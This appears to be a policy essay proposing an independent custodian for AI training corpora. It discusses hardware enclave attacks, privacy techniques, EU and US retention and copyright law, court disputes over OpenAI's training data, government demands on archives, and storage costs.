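In August, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that outside evaluators had tested one of Google's Gemini Flash Lite models with questions Google couldn't see, and without access to the model's weights. The Singapore AI Safety Institute supplied one set of questions. The industry group MLCommons supplied the other, which AVERI, an institute for AI auditing, used to run its own test. *Double Blind Evals* reports that some of Google's code was too hard to rewrite in a form that AVERI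 could inspect, and that AVERI accepted this. It also reports that Google supplied the model and the cloud and ran the service that checked the hardware's signature, so AVERI had to trust Google more than the design was meant to require.

These trials tested models, but the method would also suit a corpus. An auditor could search the data for one drug without telling the developer which drug, even on the developer's own machines. However, trusted hardware is weakest when the developer owns it. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that the attacker puts a small device between a memory chip and its slot and takes control of the operating system. The device costs about $1,000, according to the security blog Unmitigated Risk. The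 researchers used it to extract signing keys from current Intel and AMD systems. Someone with such a key can forge evidence that a program is running under protection.

Graphics processors are also vulnerable, because their protection depends on the main processor's, as *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security review of Nvidia's system, shows. SecurityWeek reports that Intel and AMD consider attacks that need physical access to be outside the scope of their products' protections, and SC Media reports that neither company plans a fix. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers extracted the root secret of an older AMD server chip without physical access, using only software.

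TEE.fail requires physical access to a machine's memory slots, so a custodian that kept the machines in its own guarded building would make the attack much harder to carry out. A developer that hosted the enclave could reach the slots at any time. Trusted hardware therefore gives a custodian useful extra protection, but it is a poor reason to leave the corpus with the company under investigation.

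### Noise, limits and split keys

Differential privacy adds random noise to each result, so that including or leaving out any one document barely changes the odds of any particular answer. At a fairly strict setting, the noise might shift a count by ten on average. A count of 3,000 contaminated test questions would still be useful, but a count of one, such as a single tenant or the one page that gave a dangerous dose, would be lost in the noise. An auditor who repeats a question can average the noise away, so the custodian has to cap the total number of questions. Differential privacy also does little to protect the developer's recipe, because an auditor could still learn the share of mathematics in the corpus almost exactly.

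Query limits would slow down anyone searching the corpus for a secret such as a door code, but they would also slow down honest auditors, who rarely know at the start which questions will matter. Bucknall and colleagues think that asking whether a dataset contains a given item could help identify copyright violations but is probably too little for an open-ended search for harmful content. A custodian could set a low limit for routine checks and raise it for an investigation, with a person monitoring the queries as they came in.

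Split keys protect the stored corpus from a single dishonest insider. Suppose the key is 7. The custodian draws a line that starts at a height of 7 and rises by 4 with each step, reaching 11, 15 and 19 after one, two and three steps. It gives one of these points to each of three organisations and destroys the key. Any two of them can draw the line through their points and find the starting height, which is the key. A line from any starting height could pass through a single point, so one organisation alone learns nothing about the key. Real systems use the same method with very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock.

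Split keys don't stop an auditor from stealing data once the enclave is open, because the organisations have already combined their points by then. Splitting the key can also delay urgent work, and if the rules made the developer's point essential, the developer could veto any audit. If any two points are enough, an audit can go ahead even if one organisation refuses to provide its point or loses it. If two organisations lose theirs, nobody can ever open the corpus again.

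## Does the law allow the corpus to be kept?

A custodian needs a legal right to hold a corpus. Other people wrote most of the text, and much of it is about people who have never heard of the developer. Recent AI laws mainly require developers to describe their training data. Some also require them to keep documents about their models, but not to keep the data itself. Older privacy and copyright laws do cover the data, and they mostly push developers towards deleting it.

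### What developers have to describe

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using the format in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The summary covers every stage from pretraining to fine-tuning. Developers name the large public datasets they used and list the top 10 percent of web domains by volume of material supplied. They give the amount of text, images or other data only within one of three very broad ranges, and they can keep the data mixture secret. They can also leave out the names of some private datasets if the public doesn't already know about them.

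The Commission decided that listing individual works would go beyond a "summary", and its AI Office won't check whether a developer used a particular work. In the drug dose example, the summary might show that the developer had scraped a health forum, but not whether it had kept the page with the wrong dose.

A developer that doesn't comply can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could not impose these fines until August 2026, and the largest developers seem to have taken advantage of the delay. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz reported in March 2026, in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, that OpenAI, Google and xAI had published no summary in the required form. They graded five summaries from other developers and passed four, including those for Hugging Face's SmolLM and the Swiss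 model Apertus. If small teams can do this, frontier developers can too. Some of the missing summaries weren't yet due, because models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027.

California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, is similar. Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), a law firm's guide, lists 12 things that developers must disclose in a "high-level summary". These include the datasets' sources or owners, whether the data contains copyrighted works or personal information, how the developer cleaned it, and when the developer first used it. OpenAI and Anthropic both published summaries, but neither named any datasets. OpenAI wrote that its data includes material "that may be protected by copyright". Anthropic gave somewhat more detail, for example that it collects public web pages with its own crawler.

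xAI sued to overturn the law, arguing that it forces companies to give away trade secrets. A federal court ruled against xAI in March, and the company is appealing, according to Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*. Orr also makes a more basic criticism, which is that even a detailed list of contents wouldn't explain why a developer chose them. Developers build datasets by trial and error, then write a tidy account afterwards. A deposit would help with this because it would contain the filter code, the rejected data and the instructions to raters as they were at the time. It wouldn't record every conversation in which somebody made a choice.

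A bill in the US Senate would require developers to give more detail about copyrighted works. IPWatchdog's *CLEAR Act Would Establish Notice Requirements for Copyrighted Works in AI Training* (2026) reports that developers would have to give notice of the copyrighted works they trained on, and that copyright owners could sue developers that didn't. The bill would still require developers to describe their data rather than keep it, although a developer that had deleted its data might struggle to comply.

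### What developers have to keep

The AI Act also requires developers to write confidential technical documentation, which the AI Office can request. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025) is a voluntary guide to meeting this requirement. Developers that sign it promise to update the documentation, protect it from accidental changes, and keep the old versions until 10 years after the model goes on the market.

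Ten years would be a good retention period for a corpus, but it applies only to the documentation, which is a few pages long. On the form, the developer describes how it trained the model, in a recommended 400 words, and why it made its main design choices, in a recommended 200. For the origin of the data, it ticks boxes such as "web crawling", "user data" and "publicly available datasets". The developer also provides evidence of the model's authenticity, such as a hash of the file. Requiring a hash of the corpus as well would add almost no work.

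Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires developers to keep their training data. SB 53, a 2025 law on severe risks from frontier models, requires developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. If they redact a published document, they must keep the full text for five years. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 required developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and to keep those records for as long as the model was in use plus five years. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to SB 53.

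Federal bills have followed the same pattern. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced by Representative Jay Obernolte in July, would require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor would have access to all records and systems "reasonably necessary" to judge whether the developer had followed its own safety policy. If that policy was to remove bioweapons material from the training data, the auditor could reasonably ask to see the data. But the retention rules in the bill's section on audits and reporting cover only documents, so the developer could already have deleted the data. The developer could also forbid the auditor from copying anything or taking it off the premises.

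| Law, code or bill | What the developer keeps | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Old versions of the model's documentation | Until 10 years after release |
| SB 53 (California) | Passages blacked out of published safety documents | 5 years |
| RAISE Act (New York), as passed in June 2025 | Records of safety tests | While the model is in use, plus 5 years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 version | The full audit report | While a model is in use, plus 5 years |
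| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 version | Passages blacked out of published reports | At least 5 years |

Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares her version with two newer proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft. All three would create a regulator that could block dangerous models. The comparison covers licensing, government evaluators and liability for a model's actions, but mentions no duty to keep training data. None of the bills would override stronger state laws, whereas a June draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have overridden AB 2013, according to Roll Call. A state could therefore pass its own retention law even if Congress passed one of these bills.

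The US Justice Department has come closest to asking companies to keep evidence. In a memorandum on 3 December 2026, Attorney General Todd Blanche told federal prosecutors to consider whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what its AI systems did and what people told them to do (Robinson, 2026, *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*). Under the memorandum, prosecutors judging a company's compliance programme should ask whether independent staff could reconstruct an AI agent's actions, and whether it was reasonable to choose a service that stores no prompts or outputs.

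This gives companies a strong reason to keep logs, since a good compliance programme can affect how prosecutors treat them. But the memorandum creates no new legal duties and prescribes no method of record-keeping. It also covers the use of AI rather than its training. If an agent changed a supplier's prices overnight, the logs would show what it did, but the cause might be a reward given in training two years earlier. A prosecutor could argue that the developer should have kept evidence of that too, though nothing in the memorandum calls for it.

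Developers have to keep relevant data once they are in a lawsuit or expect one. This duty ends with the case, and it doesn't help an auditor who starts work after the developer has lawfully deleted the data.

### Personal data

Web text contains many names, so a custodian in the EU would have to comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Under its storage limitation rule, an organisation may keep data that identifies people only as long as its purpose requires. A developer that collected the data only for training would have trouble justifying still having a copy ten years later. It would have a stronger case if it had named safety audits as a purpose from the start.

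The GDPR allows longer storage for scientific research and for archiving in the public interest, with safeguards. Its recitals, the explanatory notes at the start of the law, describe research broadly enough to include privately funded work. A study of how contamination affects test scores would probably qualify as research, but an investigation that might end in a fine looks more like law enforcement. The recitals describe archives more narrowly, as bodies with a legal obligation to acquire and preserve records of public interest. A charity that decided to collect training corpora wouldn't have that obligation.

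People can also ask for their data to be erased. If the dentist asked the custodian to erase the article about his dropped fraud case, the custodian could refuse on research grounds only if erasing it would make the research impossible or seriously impair it. Removing one article out of billions would rarely do that, except in an audit of whether the developer has unlearned that article, which the dentist may well want. If the developer erases its own copy at his request, it normally has to tell everyone it gave the data to, so the custodian would hear about the request even if he never contacted it.

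If someone has used the dentist's data unlawfully, he can ask them to restrict its use instead of erasing it. They may then store the article but use it only with his consent or for limited purposes such as legal claims. This is close to a sealed forget set, but the custodian couldn't choose it for him.

His article raises a further problem because it is about a suspected crime. The GDPR permits processing data about criminal convictions and offences only under official control or where a law authorises it with suitable safeguards. It also sets separate, strict rules for data on health, religion and political opinions. A corpus of web pages contains all of these, and no software could find every instance. I think this is the hardest argument to answer for passing a law before anyone sets up a custodian in Europe.

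### Orders to destroy data

US regulators sometimes order a company to delete data along with anything it built from that data. In a 2021 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the photo app company Everalbum had to delete the face data it had collected without consent and the face-recognition models it had trained on customers' pictures. A 2023 order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid also required it to tell other companies that had received its face-recognition images to delete them. An order with the same terms against an AI developer would require it to tell the custodian to delete its copy of the data.

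Such orders stop a company from profiting from data it shouldn't have had, but they also destroy the evidence of what it did. An auditor checking whether the company had used the same pictures in a later model would have nothing to compare that model's training data against.

Copyright settlements can also require a developer to destroy training data. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued over books that Anthropic had downloaded from two pirate libraries, and in 2025 the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion. It also agreed that, after the final judgment, it would destroy the downloaded files and the copies made from them, unless it had a legal duty to preserve them. The settlement doesn't require it to destroy any model. Once the files are gone, it will be much harder to check which of those books influenced a model that is still in use.

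If a law had already required Anthropic to deposit its corpus, the company could have argued that the custodian's copy fell under the exception for preservation duties. A later law might come too late. The parties to a future settlement could avoid the problem without a new law by agreeing that the developer will destroy its own copies and that a custodian will keep one under seal. Authors might prefer this because they could then test the developer's promises about later models. But the parties can't bind people outside the case, and some authors will want the files destroyed.

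### Copyright in Europe

Giving a corpus to a custodian means copying it, and copying a protected work without permission is an infringement unless an exception applies. The EU's 2019 copyright directive has two exceptions for text and data mining, which it defines as automated analysis of digital material to produce information. That definition covers searching a corpus for test questions, but not an auditor reading 40 web pages about a drug.

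| | Article 3 | Article 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may copy | Research organisations, and libraries, museums and archives | Anyone |
| For what | Mining for scientific research | Mining for any purpose |
| Can the owner opt out? | No | Yes |
| How long may copies last? | As long as research needs them, including to verify results | As long as the mining needs them |

A commercial developer has to rely on Article 4, which doesn't mention verification. It could argue that later audits are also mining, so it still needs the copies. That reading is reasonable, but it is untested as a basis for a ten-year archive. A university acting as custodian could try to rely on Article 3, but that covers copies the university makes for its own research, and a regulator's audit may not count as research. Both articles also require lawful access to the original. Corpora containing pirated books most need an audit,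 but they have the least legal protection because the books fail this requirement no matter who holds them.

Recital 15 of the directive describes something close to a custodian. It states that researchers may need to keep their copies so that others can verify the results. The copies should be stored in a secure environment, and member states may appoint "trusted bodies" to hold them. But the recital applies only to research copies under Article 3, and a recital can't create an exception by itself.

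Germany introduced a similar rule in March 2018. Researchers who had built a corpus for non-commercial mining had to delete it when the project ended, but they could first send it to a library, archive or similar institution for permanent storage. Germany replaced the rule in 2021 when it implemented the directive, and researchers may now keep their own copies securely for as long as the research or its verification requires. The old rule is the better model for AI audits because it let an institution with no stake in the results keep the corpus after the researchers had deleted their copies.

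### Fair use in the United States

US law has no specific exception for text and data mining. Courts decide whether a copy is fair use by weighing its purpose, the kind of work copied, how much of it was copied and the effect on the market for the original. Several rulings support a custodian's case for fair use. In 2009 an appeals court allowed the company behind Turnitin to store students' essays in full to detect plagiarism. In 2014 another appeals court allowed HathiTrust to keep its scanned books so that people could search them. In 2015 the same court allowed Google to scan books for its search service and to give each partner library copies of the books it had supplied.

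The Google case is the closest to a deposit, because Google gave libraries whole copies of books. But unlike those libraries, a custodian would own none of the works in the corpus. The court also considered whether hackers could get at Google's scans and found the company's security good enough, so a custodian's security would be part of its legal case.

The recent rulings on AI are less settled. In June 2025 the judge in the Bartz case ruled that training on books was fair use, but that downloading pirated copies to build a permanent library was not. Two days later another judge ruled for Meta on the evidence before him, but warned that training would often be unlawful if the model's output flooded the market for the originals. Earlier that year, a third judge rejected the fair use defence of Ross Intelligence, which had used a rival's legal summaries to build a competing search tool.

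None of these cases was about giving a corpus to an auditor. The Bartz ruling matters most because the judge treated training and keeping as separate uses, each needing its own justification. Even if training was lawful, a developer would have to defend the custodian's copy separately, as an audit record. It would have a good argument, since nobody would read a sealed corpus instead of buying a book. The argument is weakest for pirated files. A court might accept that keeping them as evidence differs from keeping them for future training, but a custodian would take a serious risk by relying on that.

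Whether licensed data can be kept also depends on the contract. A newspaper that sold a developer access to its archive may have forbidden the developer to pass on the text, and fair use won't usually excuse a breach of contract. In the EU, a contract can override Article 4 but not Article 3. Developers negotiating new licences could ask for permission to deposit the data. For existing licences, they would have to go back to each supplier.

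### Material that nobody may hold

Possessing some web data is a crime. In 2023 researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory examined LAION-5B, a list of nearly six billion links to captioned images, which developers had used to train image generators. They found more than 3,200 entries that they suspected led to child sexual abuse material, and outside organisations confirmed about 1,000. The list held no images, but anyone who had downloaded the linked images might have had illegal ones. LAION, the non-profit that made the list, withdrew it and in 2024 released a version with 2,236 links removed.

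US law offers little protection to anyone who knowingly keeps images of child sexual abuse. A person who had fewer than three has a defence if they promptly destroyed or reported them. Online services that report abuse material to the national clearinghouse must preserve it for a year, but that duty exists to help the police and wouldn't cover a research archive.

The developer should therefore screen the corpus for illegal images, report any it finds and remove them before the deposit. It can leave each removed file's fingerprint in the Merkle tree so that an auditor can count the missing files, though nobody could replay the training steps that used them. Screening will miss some images, so the custodian needs clear instructions on whom to tell if it discovers one and how quickly to remove it.

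The law is less clear on hazardous text. In the UK it is an offence to possess information likely to be useful to a terrorist unless the holder has a reasonable excuse, which can include academic research. A custodian holding everything a developer's weapons filter had removed would probably have such an excuse, but would want written confirmation from the government before taking delivery.

### The smallest change that would work

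A law could make custody possible without requiring developers to take part. It would name a custodian and oblige it to preserve the corpora that developers deposit for safety audits. That obligation would give the custodian a much stronger case for relying on the GDPR's rules for archives, and the same law could authorise the custodian to hold data about health and criminal offences, with safeguards. Individuals could still ask the custodian to erase or seal their data, and the law would need to state when an unfinished audit justified delaying a response to such a request.

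The EU could amend Article 4's copyright exception to let developers also keep copies for verification by the named custodian. It would also need to let auditors read a document when a search gives them a reason to. Pirated works need a separate provision because Article 4 doesn't cover them. The law could borrow from Germany's old rule and let a developer that must delete pirated files first send one sealed copy to the custodian, for use only as evidence. In the United States, Congress could add a similar exception to the Copyright Act and let courts and the FTC order a sealed deposit where they would now order destruction.

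The permission should exclude child sexual abuse material and have an end date. Ten years after the model's release would match how long signatories of the EU's Code already keep their documentation.

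## Could governments and courts demand the deposited data?

A custodian with legal permission to hold a corpus still couldn't refuse every demand for it. At present, an investigator seeking training data from five developers has to serve five demands and argue with five legal departments, each protecting its own trade secrets. A custodian might hold all five corpora together, with web addresses, dates and a search index. One order could then cover everything, and the custodian might lack the money or the motive to fight it.

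A corpus includes material that a search of the public web would miss, such as pages that people have since taken down, private documents that filters removed and sometimes users' conversations. A detective or an immigration officer might want this material for reasons unrelated to AI. Similarly, in 2019 a Florida detective got a warrant to search the whole database of GEDmatch, a genealogy site where people upload DNA profiles to find relatives. The database covered about a million people, including those who had refused to let the police use their profiles. The company complied within a day.

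### Whom each power reaches

| Who wants the data | Main instrument | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act | The model's developer |
| US regulator, such as the FTC | Civil investigative demand, a form of subpoena | Anyone with relevant records |
| US criminal investigators | Grand jury subpoena or search warrant | Anyone with evidence, whether or not they are a suspect |
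| US criminal investigators, for data in the cloud | Warrant, extended abroad by the CLOUD Act of 2018 | Cloud and communications companies under US jurisdiction, wherever their servers are |
| Party to a US lawsuit | Discovery request or subpoena | The other side, and outsiders with evidence |
| Foreign government | Treaty request, or its own law | The custodian, through local courts, or anyone with staff or servers in that country |

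Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission require a developer's technical documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance. Under Article 92, the Commission or its appointed experts can evaluate the model itself, and ask for its source code, if the documents aren't enough or to investigate a systemic risk. Neither article mentions training data or a custodian. The Act's separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, provide for national authorities to get "full access" to training datasets, but again from the developer. A developer that had deleted its own copy after making a deposit could say it no longer had the data, so a custody law would have to extend these powers to the custodian.

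US regulators and prosecutors could demand the data directly from the custodian. The CLOUD Act matters if the custodian rents storage, because investigators could serve a warrant on the cloud company instead. If the custodian alone holds the decryption keys, the cloud company can hand over only encrypted files, and the Act doesn't require it to decrypt them.

Intelligence agencies mostly direct their legal demands at communications companies, but they are also interested in large datasets. A 2024 British law created a warrant that lets them search bulk personal data held by another organisation, by arrangement with that organisation. A custodian could decline, though perhaps not easily if the British government funded it. China's 2017 intelligence law gives organisations less choice because it requires them to support intelligence work.

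A promise of secrecy gives little protection against foreign requests. From 2001, researchers working for Boston College interviewed former paramilitaries from Northern Ireland and promised to keep the tapes sealed until the speakers died. In 2011 the UK used a treaty to have US prosecutors subpoena some of the tapes for a murder investigation. A US appeals court refused to recognise a right to keep the tapes secret, but later cut the number of interviews the college had to hand over from 85 to 11.

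### Searching OpenAI's training data

Courts have already had to arrange access to a frontier developer's training data. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and a dozen similar cases were sent to Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan in April 2025 (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). OpenAI proposed that the publishers' lawyers and experts search the data on its laptops in a room in San Francisco, and didn't give them a copy. The two sides agreed on a protocol in October 2024.

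In a joint letter to the court a few weeks later, the publishers reported that they had spent 27 person-days on the search and found millions of their works, but had lost many hours to nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. OpenAI replied in the same letter that it had provided several hundred terabytes of text, built a powerful virtual machine and installed hundreds of software tools. It blamed the disruptions on badly formed searches that had overloaded the system, and added that authors and other publishers had carried out inspections without such trouble.

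The publishers wanted OpenAI to state which of the nearly 20 million works they had listed it had used to train each model. OpenAI counted this as almost 500 million separate requests. A custodian with an index like Infini-gram mini could automate much of this work. At half a second per search, one machine could look up one distinctive phrase from each work in about four months, and 100 machines could do it in just over a day.

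In November 2024 OpenAI's engineers erased the publishers' programs and search results from one of the virtual machines. *NYT To OpenAI* (Karpan, 2024) reported that a week's worth of results was lost and that the publishers' own lawyers called the erasure accidental. OpenAI disputed the publishers' account, and the two sides argued over whether anyone had deleted evidence or only reformatted it (Mealey's, *OpenAI Disputes Claim It Ruined News Plaintiffs AI Search Results*, 2024). Either way, an auditor's work should be kept on machines that the developer's staff can't alter.

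The publishers now believe that much of this effort was unnecessary. In a motion for sanctions in July, the News Plaintiffs (2026) argue that OpenAI told the court in 2024 that it had no efficient way to search its training data, although it had already searched for their work in a programme called Project Giraffe. They rely on an OpenAI witness's testimony from April 2026, most of which is blacked out in the public version of the motion. OpenAI had earlier told the court that the Giraffe tool didn't work in a way that matched the publishers' request. If the publishers are right, they spent two years on a problem that OpenAI could have solved, and a custodian that ran the searches itself would have spared them most of that effort.

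According to the same motion, OpenAI used an AI tool to make 19 billion redactions in a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, and the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, called the result "unusable". OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions the following month. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the judge ordered OpenAI to hand over another 88 million logs and postponed a decision on an earlier request for sanctions.

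### The deleted books

Authors suing OpenAI in the same court can't examine some of the data they want because it no longer exists. Their brief, the Class Plaintiffs' *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), describes how OpenAI employees downloaded books from the pirate site Library Genesis, starting in 2018. OpenAI called the resulting datasets "Libgen1" and "Libgen2" internally, and "Books1" and "Books2" in its GPT-3 paper.

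In a letter to the court, OpenAI (2025) said it removed both datasets in July 2022, more than a year before the Authors Guild sued, and gave "non-use" as the reason. The authors suing OpenAI find this suspicious. Their brief in *In Re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025) points out that OpenAI consulted its lawyers first and reports deleting no other training datasets.

Judge Wang ruled in November 2025 that OpenAI had to hand over its lawyers' messages about the deletion. Judge Stein set her order aside in February 2026, according to *Privilege Preserved*, the law firm Sterne Kessler's account of the ruling. He held that a company can state why it deleted data without giving up the confidentiality of its legal advice. He also agreed with her that the authors suing OpenAI hadn't shown probable cause to believe that the messages furthered or concealed a crime.

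Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Risks Billions as Court Weighs Privilege in Copyright Row* explains that a court that finds a company destroyed evidence to keep it out of a lawsuit can tell the jury to assume the evidence was unfavourable. That could punish the company, but it wouldn't show what the evidence contained. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) states that, of the seven models in the case, only GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were trained on material from Library Genesis. With a sealed copy of the two Library Genesis datasets, a court could search the later models' training data for the same books.

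The News Plaintiffs mentioned in their July 2026 motion that the authors intended to file a separate motion about the destroyed data. The authors and OpenAI have since asked Judge Stein to decide the main copyright questions without a trial. They finished their written arguments in November, and the court has not yet scheduled a hearing, according to the Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026).

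### The census in wartime

Statistical agencies have the strongest legal protection against such demands. US law lets the Census Bureau use people's answers only for statistics and forbids it from showing individual answers to other departments. In 1982 the Supreme Court ruled that local governments disputing their population counts couldn't get the bureau's address lists through a lawsuit or a freedom of information request.

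In 1961 the Supreme Court ruled that the law protecting census forms covered only the Census Bureau's copies, so the FTC could demand the copies a paper company had kept in its own files. Congress extended the protection to companies' copies the next year. A law on training data shouldn't protect the copies developers keep, because a developer could then withhold its own files from a court simply by depositing them.

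The census protection failed when the government most wanted the data. Early in 1942 the bureau gave the army counts of Japanese Americans for areas as small as city blocks, and the army used them to help force about 120,000 people into camps. The confidentiality rule didn't forbid sharing these counts because they were statistics. In March 1942 Congress also let the bureau share individual records for the war effort. In August 1943 the Treasury, which then ran the Secret Service, asked for the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. The bureau supplied them for 79 people within a week, according to documents that the historian Margo Anderson and the statistician William Seltzer published in 2007.

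Output checkers look for results that identify a person or a firm, so they could have stopped the list of names but not the block counts. A corpus custodian would also need to ask whether a result, such as a count of posts in a minority language by town, could harm a group. A later legislature could weaken any statute that protects the corpus. Congress again weakened a promise of confidentiality in 2001, when it let the Justice Department seek court orders for education survey records in terrorism investigations.

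### Tax and social security records

Since 2025 the US government has been reusing records that people gave to particular agencies for other purposes. In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to remove barriers to sharing unclassified data with each other. The next month the IRS, the tax authority, agreed to help immigration officers find people. The officers asked for the addresses of about 1.28 million people and received about 47,000. A federal judge blocked further sharing in November 2025 and found in February 2026 that the IRS had broken the tax confidentiality law tens of thousands of times. In a separate case that month, an appeals court declined to block the agreement.

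The Social Security Administration gave staff from the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting team, access to its records. A judge restricted this access, but the Supreme Court lifted the restrictions in June 2025 while the case continued. In January 2026 the Justice Department acknowledged that team members had shared data through an outside server the agency hadn't approved, and that the agency couldn't determine exactly what they had shared.

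These disputes involved administrative records, which have weaker protection than census answers, so they aren't evidence that the census law has failed again. But they show that departments can share data by agreement, without a subpoena that anyone could challenge. A custodian inside a government department would face the same pressure from colleagues and ministers to share data. By the time a court ruled against the sharing, other departments might already have copies.

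### When a state closes its archive

A government can also make an archive useless by neglecting it. NSF's *Standard Application Process (SAP) Portal Applicant User Guide* (2026) explains how researchers apply for confidential data from 16 US statistical agencies and units. As of June, two of them had stopped taking some or all applications. The National Center for Education Statistics was accepting no new applications and had paused its review of existing ones "until further notice". The Education Department had dismissed nearly all of the centre's staff the year before. The IRS's statistics division had postponed its research programme and set no date for deciding whether to resume it.

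The agencies normally have 12 weeks to decide on an application for one agency's data, or 24 weeks if it involves several. These deadlines didn't prevent the pauses, and agencies can ask for more time. An auditor investigating dangerous drug doses couldn't wait for a department to hire new staff. A custody law should therefore let an auditor ask a judge for access if the custodian misses its deadline.

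Public data can disappear too. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Availability of Federal Data* (2026), several news outlets reported the apparent removal of datasets from Data.gov, the US government's data catalogue, in January 2025. The law sets out how agencies add information to the catalogue but not whether or how they may remove it, and it doesn't explicitly require them to keep old versions. The catalogue only links to data that each agency stores, so it provides no backup. A law covering deposited training data would need to forbid early destruction and require someone outside the government to check regularly that the files still exist.

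### What could protect the deposit

A legal privilege would work best if it depended on the subject of the investigation. Courts and regulators could use a deposit in a case about the developer or its model, but nobody could use it to investigate people who appear in the text. For example, a dentist could use the deposit to prove that a model had learned from an article about his arrest, but the police couldn't search it for other stories about him. The privilege would have to cover voluntary sharing as well as subpoenas. Its main weakness is that a legislature could repeal it, most likely in an emergency, when people would need it.

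Storing the data in another country protects it less than it seems to. In a lawsuit, a US court can order a company to produce any documents it controls, including those it has a right to get back from someone else. The Supreme Court ruled in 1987 that a foreign law against disclosure doesn't remove that power. If a developer could withdraw its deposit from a Swiss vault, a court could order it to do so. The deposit agreement would therefore have to deny the developer that right, and the vault would have to keep its keys away from any US cloud company. Storing the data in Switzerland would also expose it to demands from the Swiss government and courts, and to US intelligence agencies, which face fewer legal limits abroad than at home.

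Splitting the keys between organisations in three countries, so that any two can open the archive, would stop a government from getting in by pressuring only its own keyholder. But close allies often help each other with investigations, as the UK and the United States did over the Boston College tapes. Split keys also don't protect against an order for an auditor's notes.

Developers could challenge a demand in court if the custodian notified them of it, but courts often forbid such notice. In a 2016 lawsuit, Microsoft said it had received nearly 2,600 secrecy orders in 18 months, more than two-thirds of which had no end date. Notice can also be undesirable, since a developer under investigation might alter its model or records. And the custodian couldn't notify the millions of people whose words are in the corpus. Legislators could provide for an independent lawyer to argue on their behalf,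 and require the custodian to publish how many demands it receives each year.

A fixed expiry date limits the damage because nobody can seize data that the custodian has already destroyed. Setting the date before any dispute would also prevent suspicion like that surrounding OpenAI's deleted books. But a court can suspend deletion. In May 2025 Judge Wang of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York ordered OpenAI to keep all ChatGPT output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had asked it to delete. The parties agreed in October to end that continuing duty, in the court's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). A custodian holding many developers' data might be under such an order almost all the time, so the law should confine each order to the deposit at issue in the case.

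The privilege and the split keys would work best together, because a government would then have to change its own law and get help from a keyholder abroad to misuse the archive.

### When courts and regulators should get in

Denying courts any access to the deposit would mostly benefit developers. Suppose a patient who took a dangerous dose on a model's advice sues the developer. She may need to show that the developer's own tests had flagged the page containing the bad advice, or that training had rewarded confident answers. If she couldn't use the deposit, the developer could delete its own copy and truthfully say it had no such records.

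A judge could require her to ask the developer first, and then to ask the custodian a specific question, such as whether the page was in the training data and how often it appeared. The custodian would run the search and report the answer, and the judge would read the page in private if its wording mattered. This would expose far less text than the search in San Francisco, where the publishers' lawyers and experts had access to hundreds of terabytes. It would also help people who can't afford weeks of experts' time.

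Developers will object that a deposit made for safety research would become evidence against them, and many might refuse to take part if deposit were voluntary. The objection has some force, particularly for records that a developer would create only for the deposit. But plaintiffs can already demand whatever data a developer still has. Custody mainly changes the outcome when the developer has deleted the data or the two sides disagree about what it contains, which is when a court most needs an independent copy.

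Regulators will sometimes need an answer before a court can review their request. For example, if patients are still receiving dangerous advice, a medicines regulator should be able to have the custodian run a narrow search the same day, provided that a judge reviews the request within a week and can order the regulator to destroy what it received.

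## What would custody cost, and who would pay?

A custodian that can run an urgent search the same day needs staff on duty, and they would probably be its largest expense. The estimate below covers one custodian holding one 90 TB text corpus, the size of Qwen2.5's, for ten years. It assumes that prices stay at their autumn 2026 levels.

### Storage

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, is a convenient yardstick because it publishes its rates. Its cheapest archive class costs $0.00099 per gigabyte a month, but retrieving a file typically takes 12 to 48 hours. Keeping three archive copies of the 90,000 gigabytes of text for 120 months would cost about $32,000 (90,000 × $0.00099 × 3 × 120). In the standard class, files are available immediately, and Jon Toor of the storage company Cloudian lists the monthly rate per gigabyte as $0.023 for the first 50 TB, $0.022 for the next 450 TB and $0.021 after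 that.

| Three copies for ten years | 90 TB of text | 10 petabytes of text, images and video |
|---|---|---|
| All archive | $32,000 | $3.6 million |
| One standard, two archive | $265,000 | $27.6 million |
| All standard | $731,000 | $75.8 million |

The middle option suits text because auditors can start work immediately. For 10 petabytes, the custodian would do better to archive everything and restore only what an audit needs.

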